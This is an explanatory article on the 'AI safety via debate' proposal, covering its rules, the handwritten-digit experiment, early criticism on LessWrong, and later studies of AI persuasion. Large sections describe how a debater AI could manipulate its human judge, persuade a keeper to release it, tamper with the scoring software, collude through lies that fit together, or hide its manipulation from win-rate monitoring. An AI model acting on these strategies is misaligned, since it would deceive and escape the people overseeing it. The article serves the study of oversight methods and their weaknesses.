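# Early objections to AI safety via debate, 2018–2019

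## What did the 2018 paper propose, and who objected to it?

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems in which two systems argue about a question and a human judge decides which of them won. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while they worked at OpenAI. They hoped that a system trained to win these debates would learn that telling the truth is the best way to win. Criticism followed within days, much of it on the web forum LessWrong, but the three researchers had already raised many of the objections themselves.

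Debate responds to a weakness in a common way of training AI, in which people mark which of a system's behaviours are safe and useful, and training shifts the system toward those behaviours. This requires people who can tell good behaviour from bad. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post in which Amodei and Irving announced the paper on May 3, gives two cases where people might be unable to do this: a system that acts in a computer-security environment, and a system that coordinates a large set of industrial robots. People rating such a system may only be able to judge how its behaviour looks, and the system can then learn bad behaviour that looks good to them.

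Irving and his co-authors wanted AI to help with the rating. If one system proposes an action, another system of equal ability can search for flaws in it and point them out to the human, who then only has to recognise them. The blog post compares the arrangement to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. The jurors could not have done the experts' work, but they may be able to tell which expert has the better argument.

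### The rules of the game

The paper turns this into a five-step game with two AI debaters, named Alice and Bob.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
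5. That debater wins and the other loses. The game is zero-sum (whatever one player gains, the other loses), and each debater aims only to raise its own chance of winning.

In training, the system plays the game against a copy of itself and learns from its wins and losses. This method, called self-play, had recently produced very strong Go programs. To save human time, Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested training a second model to predict the human's verdicts and letting it judge most of the games. They also pointed out that once training is over, a user can stop the game after step 2 and take the answer without reading a debate, because the training debates have already shaped which answers the system gives.

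In the paper's running example, a person asks where to go on vacation and judges a debate between Alice, who answers Alaska, and Bob, who answers Bali. The person cannot compare every destination in every respect, and Bali sounds better because it is warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali, which the person had not considered. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater makes a statement that the other does not expect to persuade the judge to reject.

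Four short remarks cover only a tiny fraction of what one could say about Alaska and Bali, but they are informative because of how the debaters choose them. If Alice is playing to win, she leads with her strongest objection to Bali, so when she raises the passport problem, the judge can take that as a sign that she had nothing better. The judge couldn't do this if Alice were free to start over whenever an argument went badly. The rules therefore treat switching answers as admitting defeat, and Alice loses if she says "Wait, no...Hawaii!" after Bob has answered her.

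Under another rule, a debater wins by exposing a flaw in a single argument, even if the opponent made several, whereas a speaker in competitive debating loses marks for leaving any of the opponent's arguments unanswered. This lets the debaters skip everything they agree on and follow one disputed point to its end. The authors expected some judges to find the rule unnatural, so judges need explicit instructions. A judge who has heard Bob make one moving point and one misleading one may still believe the moving point after Alice has exposed the other. The judge should also reward a debater who says a question is too hard to answer, if the debater can defend that claim against the opponent.

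### The claim on which the proposal rests

Debate produces honest answers only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. The authors hoped this was true because a liar has to keep a false story consistent with all the facts around it, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. As the debaters argue over smaller and smaller points, they should reach one that the judge can check unaided. If lying is indeed harder, then under optimal play, where neither debater could do better by changing strategy, both tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

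The debaters, Alice and Bob, pick their own answers, so neither is assigned the false side, unlike a lawyer, who has to argue for the client. The authors thought the best outcome would be for both debaters to be honest.

The paper's theoretical support comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited computing time who checks answers directly can handle problems in a class called NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. The same judge, watching two perfect debaters, can handle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most computer scientists believe is far larger. The result assumes a judge who never errs and debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving, Christiano and Amodei called it an analogy and left it to experiments to determine whether real people can judge well enough.

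They had come to debate through Christiano's amplification proposal, in which a human answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions for AI systems to answer. The two methods can in theory solve much the same problems, but in the basic form of amplification the human must think of a subquestion that would reveal an error, whereas in debate an opponent with a stake in the result looks for it. In the vacation example, if a person can compare any two destinations, a debate needs only two steps, since Alice names a place and Bob names a better one if he can. Amplification has to divide the whole list repeatedly, and the number of levels grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

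### The experiment with handwritten digits

In 2018 language models were too weak to hold a debate worth judging, so the authors tested the idea on pictures. The debaters also needed an advantage over the judge. The authors had no systems that could out-think a person, so they let the debaters see more than the judge did.

The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The authors trained a neural network to identify a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels, then used it as the judge without training it further. Two players saw the whole image. The honest debater, meaning the player assigned the correct answer, named the true digit at the start, and the other player named a false one. They then took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time to support their answers, six in total or four in a harder version. The player whose digit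 the judge rated more likely won.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar commits to a digit | Debate, liar may change digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The authors ran each image against all nine possible lies and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded, so the honest player had to hold off every false answer. This made the comparison fairer, since the judge in a debate compared only two digits, while the judge alone had to pick among ten.

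Most of the gain at four pixels disappeared when the liar did not have to commit to one wrong answer, as the last column shows. In that version, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, so the liar could adapt the lie to the pixels already revealed. The comparison is a small-scale test of the rule against switching to Hawaii in the vacation example.

Moving second also helped. With six pixels and a liar that had committed to its answer, the honest player won 90.4% of games when the liar went first and 87.4% when the honest player did. "AI safety via debate" suggested several remedies for debates where speaking order matters: simultaneous statements, two debates with the order reversed, or a points handicap like the one in Go.

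The judge was especially easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. OpenAI attributed this to the rule against showing black pixels. Without that rule, an honest player could have refuted a false claim of an 8 at once by pointing to a black spot where an 8 would have ink.

In the pixel experiment, a search program rather than players trained by self-play picked each pixel, after trying 10,000 continuations of the game with full access to the judge. This comes close to ideal play, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether training would find such strategies. A more important difference from debates in words is that a revealed pixel could not be false. The liar could choose which true facts to show but could not invent any. OpenAI explained the result by saying that an image probably contains more pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie, and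 this explanation relies on the pixels being genuine. In a debate in words, no rule guarantees that a claim such as "expedited passport service takes two weeks" is true, and a judge who can't look it up has only the debaters' word. OpenAI also built a website where people could argue over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Those players could lie in words, but each still had one pixel that was certain to be genuine.

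"AI safety via debate" described the digit test as a basic experiment and presented debate in natural language as still only a proposal.

### The objections, in order of date

The paper's own authors were the first to raise objections in print. Section 5, "Reasons to worry", lists ten ways debate could fail. Several involve the judge, who may believe whatever suits them, fail to follow a long argument, or fall victim to a debater that attacks the judge's mind or the software running the game. Others concern whether honesty still wins when a question requires weighing many kinds of evidence or using concepts the judge doesn't have, and whether it is wise at all to train a powerful system to be convincing.

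Other worries concerned training, and outside commentators gave these less attention. No real system can play optimally. The authors hoped that nearly optimal debaters would sometimes miss arguments but not try to mislead, though they admitted that this was "far from a solid argument". They also described how self-play could cycle. Both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies left to expose, lose the skill of exposing them. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Making a system play against older versions of itself can sometimes prevent this, but is not guaranteed to.

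Another concern was that debate might produce weaker systems than direct training does, because part of a system's capacity may go into learning to argue. Developers would then have a reason to choose the less safe method. Irving, Christiano and Amodei replied that looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think in any case. They also replied that an answer nobody can explain may be too dangerous to use, though this will persuade only developers who are willing to wait.

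On May 5, 2018, two days after the announcement, a LessWrong user posted links to the paper and the blog post in a thread titled *AI Safety via Debate*. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to the forum, praised the paper and asked many questions about it, including how a debater could be sure of catching an opponent's attempt to manipulate the judge, and whether short debates would favour answers with short defences. He also doubted the vacation example, because a capable Alice would foresee the reply about expedited service and would not bring up the passport. Irving, who had no account on the site, replied through another user. He agreed that the example was too simple and that nobody yet had a satisfying picture of what a nearly optimal debate would look like.

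Wei Dai also asked why people don't already use this kind of debate among themselves, for instance when a company has to choose between two suppliers. Irving answered that people argue before judges quite often, but under rules written by interested parties, such as lawyers in legal debates and tenured professors in academic ones. He thought it reasonable to expect that designers could do better. One of his co-authors added that with AI the same model plays both sides, so a win is less likely to come from one speaker being smarter or smoother, though he did not think this a large advantage, because a model may argue some positions better than others.

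Two longer commentaries appeared on LessWrong the following week. On May 9, the user Vaniver reported on several rounds of the cat-or-dog game. According to Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*, a research digest dated May 14, playing had made Vaniver more optimistic about debate, but he worried that it succeeded on toy examples because they were toy examples. On May 10, Gordon Worley went through the paper section by section. He had thought about similar schemes before and did not expect debate to work, partly because a debater who discovers a better answer midway cannot adopt it.

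Irving himself took up the question of the human judge in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which he and Amanda Askell published on February 19, 2019, in Distill, an online machine learning journal. They argued that aligning AI with human values depends on open questions about human rationality, emotion and bias, and that only experiments on people can settle them. On March 6, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a long interview titled *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*. Two more LessWrong posts appeared that year, "AI Safety Debate and Its Applications" by Vojtěch Kovařík and "Problems with AI debate" by Stuart Armstrong.

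By the second half of 2019, OpenAI was running debates with human debaters, some of them paid contractors. Beth Barnes, Christiano, Irving and a colleague described that work in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. Irving has continued to work on the idea since. With Buhl, Pfau and one other colleague, he wrote a later paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out the assumptions and further research that debate would still need in order to work.

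## Could a superhuman debater manipulate or endanger the judge?

A debater earns its reward only from the judge's verdict, so training favours whatever wins the verdict, including manipulation, which exploits a weakness of the judge's mind instead of giving a good reason. Alice, for example, could manipulate the judge into picking her answer when it is wrong, or into doing something dangerous outside the game, such as running a program she has written.

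A false verdict spoils one round of training. If the same trick keeps working, the debaters learn to rely on it, and the finished system gives whatever answers fool judges. This is serious, especially when the question is whether a plan is safe, but developers who discover the problem can change the rules and train again. They may not get a chance to correct the problem if a debater does something dangerous outside the game.

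### Escape through a text channel

The fear of harm outside the game is older than the debate proposal. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei traced it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2002 he argued that people could not safely keep a very intelligent system on an isolated computer, even if they only exchanged text with it. He claimed that a mind faster and better than a human one could take over its keeper's mind through a text-only terminal and get the keeper to release it.

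A July 2002 mailing-list post, *AI-Box Experiments*, presents the argument as a conversation. One speaker predicts that the AI would make its keeper want to let it out. The other insists that he could refuse whatever the AI said. They agree to test this in a private chat of at least two hours, with one playing the AI and the other the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper may firmly resolve beforehand to refuse, and gets $10 if he holds out. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI side wins only if the gatekeeper lets it out voluntarily, and the gatekeeper must take part in the conversation without turning away from the screen.

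Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games and won, according to his later account in *shut up and do the impossible*. The players had agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can check what persuaded the gatekeepers. Two secret games between people are limited evidence about what a superhuman machine could do. But they weaken the reply that a determined person can simply refuse, because the second gatekeeper had declared beforehand that nothing Yudkowsky could say would work.

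In those games, one speaker had hours alone with the listener. A debate limits each speaker to short statements and adds an opponent, and the 2018 defence relies on both differences.

### The defence in the 2018 paper

Irving and his co-authors accepted that a strong enough misaligned system, meaning one whose aims differ from its developers', might persuade a person through text to do something dangerous. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to do this. If the rules keep every statement short, Alice would need several statements to manipulate the judge, and Bob could speak between them. Bob has a reason to warn the judge, because doing so can win him the debate. The length limit therefore protects the judge mainly by giving Bob a chance to intervene.

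They also hoped that people watching the training would notice early attacks. A debater that was learning to manipulate might, for example, start winning every game in which it spoke first. Developers could then stop the training before the manipulation did anything worse than produce bad verdicts.

They applied the same reasoning to the software that runs the game. Alice might break into it and change the scoring so that both debaters win forever, but Bob could again win by reporting her. The reasoning is weaker here because Bob's motive to report Alice is that her gain is his loss, and this attack would remove that conflict. If Bob understood the new scoring, he would gain more by keeping quiet.

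*AI Safety via Debate* concedes that training a superhuman system to be convincing "sounds dangerous", since it resembles training for deception. The paper considers making the game friendlier, for instance by rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest, but concludes that this would make matters worse. Nobody can define honesty for the training process in advance, so the two debaters could earn the reward by telling lies that fit together. The paper therefore keeps the game zero-sum, so that each debater always has a reason to expose the other. It adds that systems trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, can also learn to fool whatever gives out the reward. This is true, but the judge in a debate is usually a person or a model of one, so a debater that learns to cheat learns to mislead people.

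The paper also admits that watching for suspicious wins helps only if the first successful attacks do little damage. This defence doesn't cover what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough for bad behaviour to succeed. If Alice's first successful manipulation gets her released, the developers never see a pattern of suspicious wins.

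"AI safety via debate" also argues that good behaviour in training would not settle whether debate is safe. Debate might be safe because the debaters stay honest throughout, or because it quickly corrects a debater that suddenly turns dishonest. Developers would like both protections, but if safety depends entirely on the debaters' honesty, the ability to correct a large defection has probably been lost. This is the same danger of forgetting that the paper describes for self-play, but with much more at stake.

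### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai criticised this defence in the LessWrong thread on *AI safety via debate*. Bob can stop Alice only if he does several things in order, and Wei Dai saw no guarantee that he would do any of them.

1. Bob has to know about the same weakness in the judge that Alice is exploiting.
2. He has to recognise that Alice is exploiting it now.
3. He has to find a way to convince the judge before the attack takes effect.

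Self-play helps Bob know about the weakness, since both debaters start with the same knowledge, but Alice can search for a weakness while Bob prepares his case for Bali. Recognising the attack may be harder, because its opening statements can look like ordinary argument. Convincing the judge is probably the hardest part, because Bob must reason with someone whose judgement Alice is already impairing. The judge also cannot simply believe every accusation of manipulation, since a dishonest Bob would then make such accusations against an honest Alice.

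Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bob succeeds at each step 90% of the time, given that he managed the one before. He then completes all three steps about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and Alice's attack succeeds the other 27%. He would need a success rate of about 99.7% at every step to stop 99 attacks out of 100. A 27% failure rate might be tolerable for false verdicts, which developers can correct, but it would be far too high for attacks that need to work only once.

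Wei Dai asked how anyone could know that Bob could deal with every kind of human weakness in time. An attacker needs only one weakness for which the defence fails, so the defence has to work for all of them, including any that psychologists haven't discovered.

Wei Dai also doubted the warning signs. A debater that can manipulate the judge when it speaks first may be able to do so when it speaks second, in which case no gap between the two positions would appear. It also need not win every game, because some attacks work only when the question lets the debater disguise them as legitimate argument. His example was a judge prone to believing conspiracy theories, a weakness that might matter only for questions about history or current events.

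In self-play, the overall win rate would not reveal that a debater had learned a trick for manipulating the judge, because its opponent is a copy that has learned the same trick. The trick could show up only as a difference between the first and second speakers' win rates, and that difference could be small. Suppose that 2 questions in 100 offer a chance to use the trick, that the first speaker always wins those, and that the two sides split the rest evenly. The first speaker then wins 51 games in 100 instead of 50. Speaking order alone made a bigger difference in the digit experiment.

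Limiting the length of statements also has a drawback. In the comparison with PSPACE, the debaters' statements may grow longer as the question and answer grow. Wei Dai pointed out that if the rules fix the length for security, the number of rounds has to grow instead, and might become impractical for an answer as long as a novel or a computer program. Irving agreed. More rounds also weaken the protection, because they give Alice more sentences, and the confidence expressed in the paper was about an attack in one short sentence. To be safe, a debate would need a limit on its total length, and then it could settle fewer questions.

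Christiano did not dispute the main objection, replying that he was "not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack". Wei Dai asked whether the paper was then more optimistic than Christiano was. Christiano answered that its language was a compromise, though not far from his own view, and that short sentences help but do not fix the problem. Elsewhere in the thread, he had suggested that one debater might read the other's internal states. This could help Bob recognise an attack, but Bob would still have to persuade the judge.

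Irving's later work does not solve this problem either. In their safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues assume low stakes, meaning that no single mistake by the system can cause a catastrophe, so developers have time to find errors and train them away. This assumption excludes a manipulation that frees the system the first time it succeeds. Buhl and colleagues say only that they have ideas for extending the argument to high-stakes uses.

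### Would it help to confine the judge?

In July 2020 Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, raised the danger outside the game again, and Christiano answered him. Cohen worried that each debater has an incentive to trick the person in charge into running code that takes over the world, replaces that person, and settles the debate in the debater's favour. The presence of an opponent didn't reassure him much. He compared the debaters to two basketball players shooting at the same hoop from opposite sides, each trying to score first. Their balls may collide in the air and bounce away, but if the shot isn't too hard, one of the players will eventually score.

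The comparison challenges the assumption in Irving, Christiano and Amodei's 2018 defence that Bob would expose Alice's attack because doing so wins the game. Bob can also win by completing his own attack on the judge first. If that is easier than explaining Alice's attack to a confused judge, the contest between them gives the judge little protection.

Cohen asked how far ahead a system has to plan before it becomes dangerous. He imagined a superintelligent chatbot that prints one word at a time and tries to influence the next *N* replies that a person types. He was fairly sure that it would never construct a dangerous argument if *N* were one. If *N* were a million, he thought it very likely that the chatbot would take over the world to control those replies, and he did not rule this out at a thousand. Developers could start with a small *N* and raise it until the system just becomes useful.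 But the value of *N* that is dangerous may differ from topic to topic, and Cohen suspected that how to stop bad actors from deploying dangerous AI would be among the riskier topics to debate.

He preferred a different remedy, in which the judge would sit in a sealed room and the debate would end when the judge left. Nobody in the room could run code in the outside world. A debater that cares only about winning would have no reason to persuade the judge to do something outside, because the debate would already be over.

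The room does not prevent false verdicts, since a judge can be fooled as easily inside it as outside. Cohen accepted this. He reasoned that if people turned out to be poor judges of arguments far above their level, nobody would die as a result, and developers could keep adjusting the procedure until it worked or they gave up.

Christiano did not think that safety could be separated from the quality of the answers in this way. Debate depends on aligned systems to guide the training of new ones. If honest answers fall behind what the system in training can do, the overseers are in much the same position as a person trying to supervise a far more intelligent machine unaided. He expected such training to produce, at least in the limit, a system that kills its operators. He also thought it much harder to keep every bad influence out of a training process than to build one in which misaligned systems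 have no advantage.

Much of the disagreement is about what kind of system the training produces. Cohen's room protects against a debater that has no aims beyond the game. A system that acquired other aims during training would still have a reason to influence the judge, who will eventually leave the room and act in the world.

They also disagreed about how much time the developers of the first dangerous system would have. Cohen expected the leading one or two projects to be ahead by months, perhaps more than a year. That lead would make it worthwhile for them to control their system carefully, even if it were not the most capable design. Christiano expected many groups to have very valuable systems well before anyone built a general AI that could overpower people. He added that anyone who can't protect themselves from an AI under controlled conditions in their own lab probably can't protect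 themselves from other people's AI either. Neither persuaded the other, and Cohen suggested that researchers prepare a separate plan for each situation.

### Measurements of AI persuasion

These arguments rested on thought experiments. Researchers have since measured how far AI can shift people's opinions in conversation. In the experiments below, one persuader talked to one listener, without the opponent a debate would include. The results therefore indicate how much persuasion an opponent would have to counter, but not whether an opponent could do it.

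For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the UK to talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

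GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinion 2.9 percentage points (41%) further in conversation than with a single 200-word message, so the message alone moved opinion by about seven points. A reader can be influenced without a long exchange, although a change of opinion on a policy is much less serious than the loss of control that Yudkowsky described.

The researchers also instructed the models to use one of eight persuasion strategies. The most effective was to give many facts and pieces of evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that plain instruction. Giving the models personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the evidence on personalisation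 as conflicting and cites an earlier experiment in which messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

These results are fairly encouraging for debate. The models in these experiments persuaded people mostly by making many checkable claims, which an opponent can dispute. The results don't rule out that a far more capable system could persuade people by subtler methods.

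Hackenburg's team checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. When the team told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

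One part of the experiment comes close to training a debater without an opponent. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With openly available models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Supporters of debate hope that an opponent would reverse this effect on accuracy by exposing false claims, so that making them would hurt a debater's chances of winning.

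The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but its persuasiveness did not increase. Errors look more like a by-product of producing many claims quickly. Newer systems may also make fewer of them. In an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 study, and 95.7% of them passed the accuracy check. This suggests that the trade-off may not always hold, but a result for one model at one time does not refute it. In the same experiment, people were harder to persuade when they knew that the chatbot meant to persuade them. A judge in a debate always knows this about both sides.

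A second large study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 text conversations. The researchers randomly assigned each listener to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a neutral chat, and did not tell them whether they were talking to a person. The human persuaders included four world debating champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

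| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with a neutral chat | Further shift achieved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters spent two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

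The researchers then limited the length and speed of the AI's messages, and this part of the study comes closest to a test of short statements. Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second. With them, it averaged 55 words and took about 92 seconds, roughly like the debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. This result fits well with Christiano's view that short sentences help without solving the problem, because the limited AI was still as persuasive as these experts, who moved opinion by almost ten points. The comparison can't show how much of the change came from shorter messages alone, because the researchers limited length and speed together.

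Listeners were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. A judge who hears only Alice would therefore be a poor safeguard against a false verdict, and nearly all the protection would have to come from Bob.

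In the last experiment the researchers measured people's actions as well as their beliefs. Listeners talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect. The AI's effect on political opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading would not protect a judge, who gives a verdict as soon as the arguments end and could run a harmful program just as soon. But few people have strong reasons to refuse to give a few pence to a children's charity, so the donations are weak evidence about whether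 an AI could talk a judge into breaking a safety rule.

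## Are human judges good enough even when nobody manipulates them?

Judges can reach the wrong verdict even when nobody manipulates them, because they may hold on to what they already believe or lose track of the dispute. *AI safety via debate* lists these two problems first among its worries. In his March 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, Irving said that human flaws, including biases and ethical inconsistencies, were the most important reason for concern about the method.

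### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Compare two short arguments:

- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.
- All plants are edible. Poison ivy is a plant. Therefore poison ivy is edible.

The first argument is invalid, because many things that need water are not flowers. The second has a false first premise, but it is valid, because its conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. People with belief bias tend to accept the reasoning in the first because roses really are flowers, and to reject the reasoning in the second because its conclusion is absurd.

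In a debate, this bias favours the debater who starts on the judge's side. Suppose the judge in the vacation example wrongly believes that nobody can get a passport in under two months. Both debaters know about the expedited service, so they don't disagree about the facts. Alice can leave the judge's belief alone, while Bob has to spend his few short statements trying to change it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei saw this as a risk of following only one line of argument, because that line may depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not.

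They expected skilled debaters to learn how to influence judges' belief bias, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to strengthen and do harm if it isn't. Their comparison with complexity theory suggests that once judges are good enough, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve. They did not know whether people are that good.

### A proof that the judge cannot read

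The second problem is comprehension. *AI safety via debate* describes a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8, on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge understands almost none of these terms, so the debaters keep narrowing the dispute until they reach a single inference, such as this one:

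1. A certain forgetful functor has the free functor from Set to Group as its left adjoint.
2. There is only one such forgetful functor.
3. No functor has more than one left adjoint.
4. Therefore there is only one free functor from Set to Group.

Suppose both debaters accept the first three statements and Alice denies the fourth. A judge who knows basic mathematics but doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the fourth follows from the first three, so Bob wins. Alice can't avoid losing by rejecting the other statements one by one, because she began by saying exactly where the first mistake was.

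The judge here checks the pattern of the words without knowing what they mean, and relies on the opponent to notice any hidden flaw. Mathematicians normally say that left adjoints are unique "up to isomorphism", meaning that any two have the same structure but need not be identical. The example leaves out those words, and a lay judge would not notice. The omission is harmless here, but a dishonest debater could hide a real error in the same way. The three researchers expected the example to make readers uneasy and asked whether people can check logical steps full of words they don't understand.

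A judge may also understand every step and still lose track of the overall argument. In a debate of 100 statements, a person might be able to follow only three at a time. In theory this is enough, just as an amateur can decide who won a game of Go by checking that each move was legal and counting the final score. But people who judge this way may make more mistakes.

The problem is worse when the judge has no mechanical rule to apply. People often reason with concepts they can't define precisely, and AI systems may come to use forms of reasoning that people do not yet know. A debater would first have to convince the judge that such reasoning is sound, which may be impossible. Irving and his co-authors worried more about questions on which a debater could mislead the judge than about questions it would admit are too hard.

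### How to get better judgements

Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested five remedies for belief bias. Developers could take a majority vote of several judges, give better judges more weight, train people to judge, or change the judges' instructions and conditions. They could also find out which questions people judge badly, and not rely on debate for those.

Some findings in psychology suggested that developers could select less biased judges, since cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted people's belief bias. Instructions that directed people towards knowledge rather than belief had also raised scores on science tests. The evidence on time pressure was mixed. One experiment had found less belief bias in people who felt strong negative emotions, which is the opposite of what most people would expect, so developers would have to test the conditions for judging instead of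 relying on common sense.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell cite Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority vote among independent judges is more accurate than a single judge if each is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time. If 11 judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. The theorem assumes that judges make mistakes independently, but people who share a false belief tend to make the same mistake.

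### Testing the human side first

Irving and Askell proposed replacing both AI debaters with people rather than waiting for AI systems that could debate in words. One debater would argue for the truth, the other would lie, and a third person would judge. This experiment needs no machine learning, so social scientists could run it straight away.

Irving and Askell thought debate could amplify a judge's good or bad reasoning. It should correct errors if the judge is willing to drop a bias once someone points it out, but if the judge welcomes anything that confirms the bias, the best strategy may be to feed it. They suspected that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and misleads those below it, though they called this only an intuition. There might be a wide middle range between the two outcomes, or the threshold might differ from question to question.

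Suitable questions for debate experiments are hard to find. The experimenters must know the answer, but the judge must find the wrong answer plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge, but the judge must be able to check some facts. The full argument must be too long for one debater to write out. The honest side shouldn't win just because people give themselves away when they lie.

The cat-or-dog game meets most of these conditions but fails the last. The honest player usually won in informal games. But the judge could ask each player to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds, which is hard for a human liar but might be easy for an AI.

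OpenAI staff also held a few debates between experts. In one, about theoretical computer science, even the layperson who had been present throughout believed the liar. This judge had misunderstood the question early on, and the honest debater never found out. In a later debate about quantum computers, the judge could ask questions at any time, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater. A few informal debates aren't enough to estimate a success rate, but these suggest that judges should be able to ask questions. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that this has a risk, because a debater who knows more about the judge's thinking may find more ways to attack it.

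In their larger programme, Irving and Askell wanted to find out how well people judge without training, whether a test can identify good judges, and whether skill in one subject carries over to another. They also wanted to compare types of question, rules for debaters, training methods and teams. They hoped to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with superforecasters, the amateurs who predict world events better than many professionals.

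Some experiments would test known prejudices. In an earlier study, researchers answered job advertisements with around 5,000 résumés and found that employers responded differently to otherwise identical applicants with white-sounding and Black-sounding names. Irving and Askell asked what would happen if debaters argued over such résumés. A debater might expose the judge's prejudice or take advantage of it. The experimenters could run this test without knowing which candidates were good, because the name should make no difference.

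Their main fear was that experiments would make debate look better than it is. Experts may have little practice at lying, so the honest side could win because its opponents are much weaker at it than a trained AI would be. A failure in these experiments might therefore be more informative than a success.

### Who trains the judge model?

Even excellent human judges could not watch every training debate, so the 2018 plan has a model predict their verdicts. In his Future of Life Institute interview, Irving described a bootstrapping problem. If judging requires human-level ability, developers must build a human-level judge model before they can train the debaters. They would then have to align that model without debate, which is itself meant to align such systems.

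Irving called the bootstrapping problem "sort of unresolved". He hoped that judging would be easier than debating, because checking whether one statement is consistent with the next takes less skill than constructing a long chain of reasoning. A fairly weak model might then be good enough to judge. But a model that predicts human verdicts perfectly also reproduces human belief bias, so solving this problem would not remove the faults of human judges.

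### Experiments with human judges

The first experiments on debates in words gave conflicting results, summarised in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help judges answer hard questions about long texts. In 2023 Michael and colleagues let debaters see a source text hidden from the judge, and found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer. In 2024 Khan and colleagues extended this to debates between language models, and found that training or selecting debaters to be more persuasive made judges more accurate. In these later experiments the debaters could often win by pointing to something in the text, so they had an advantage in information but not necessarily in reasoning.

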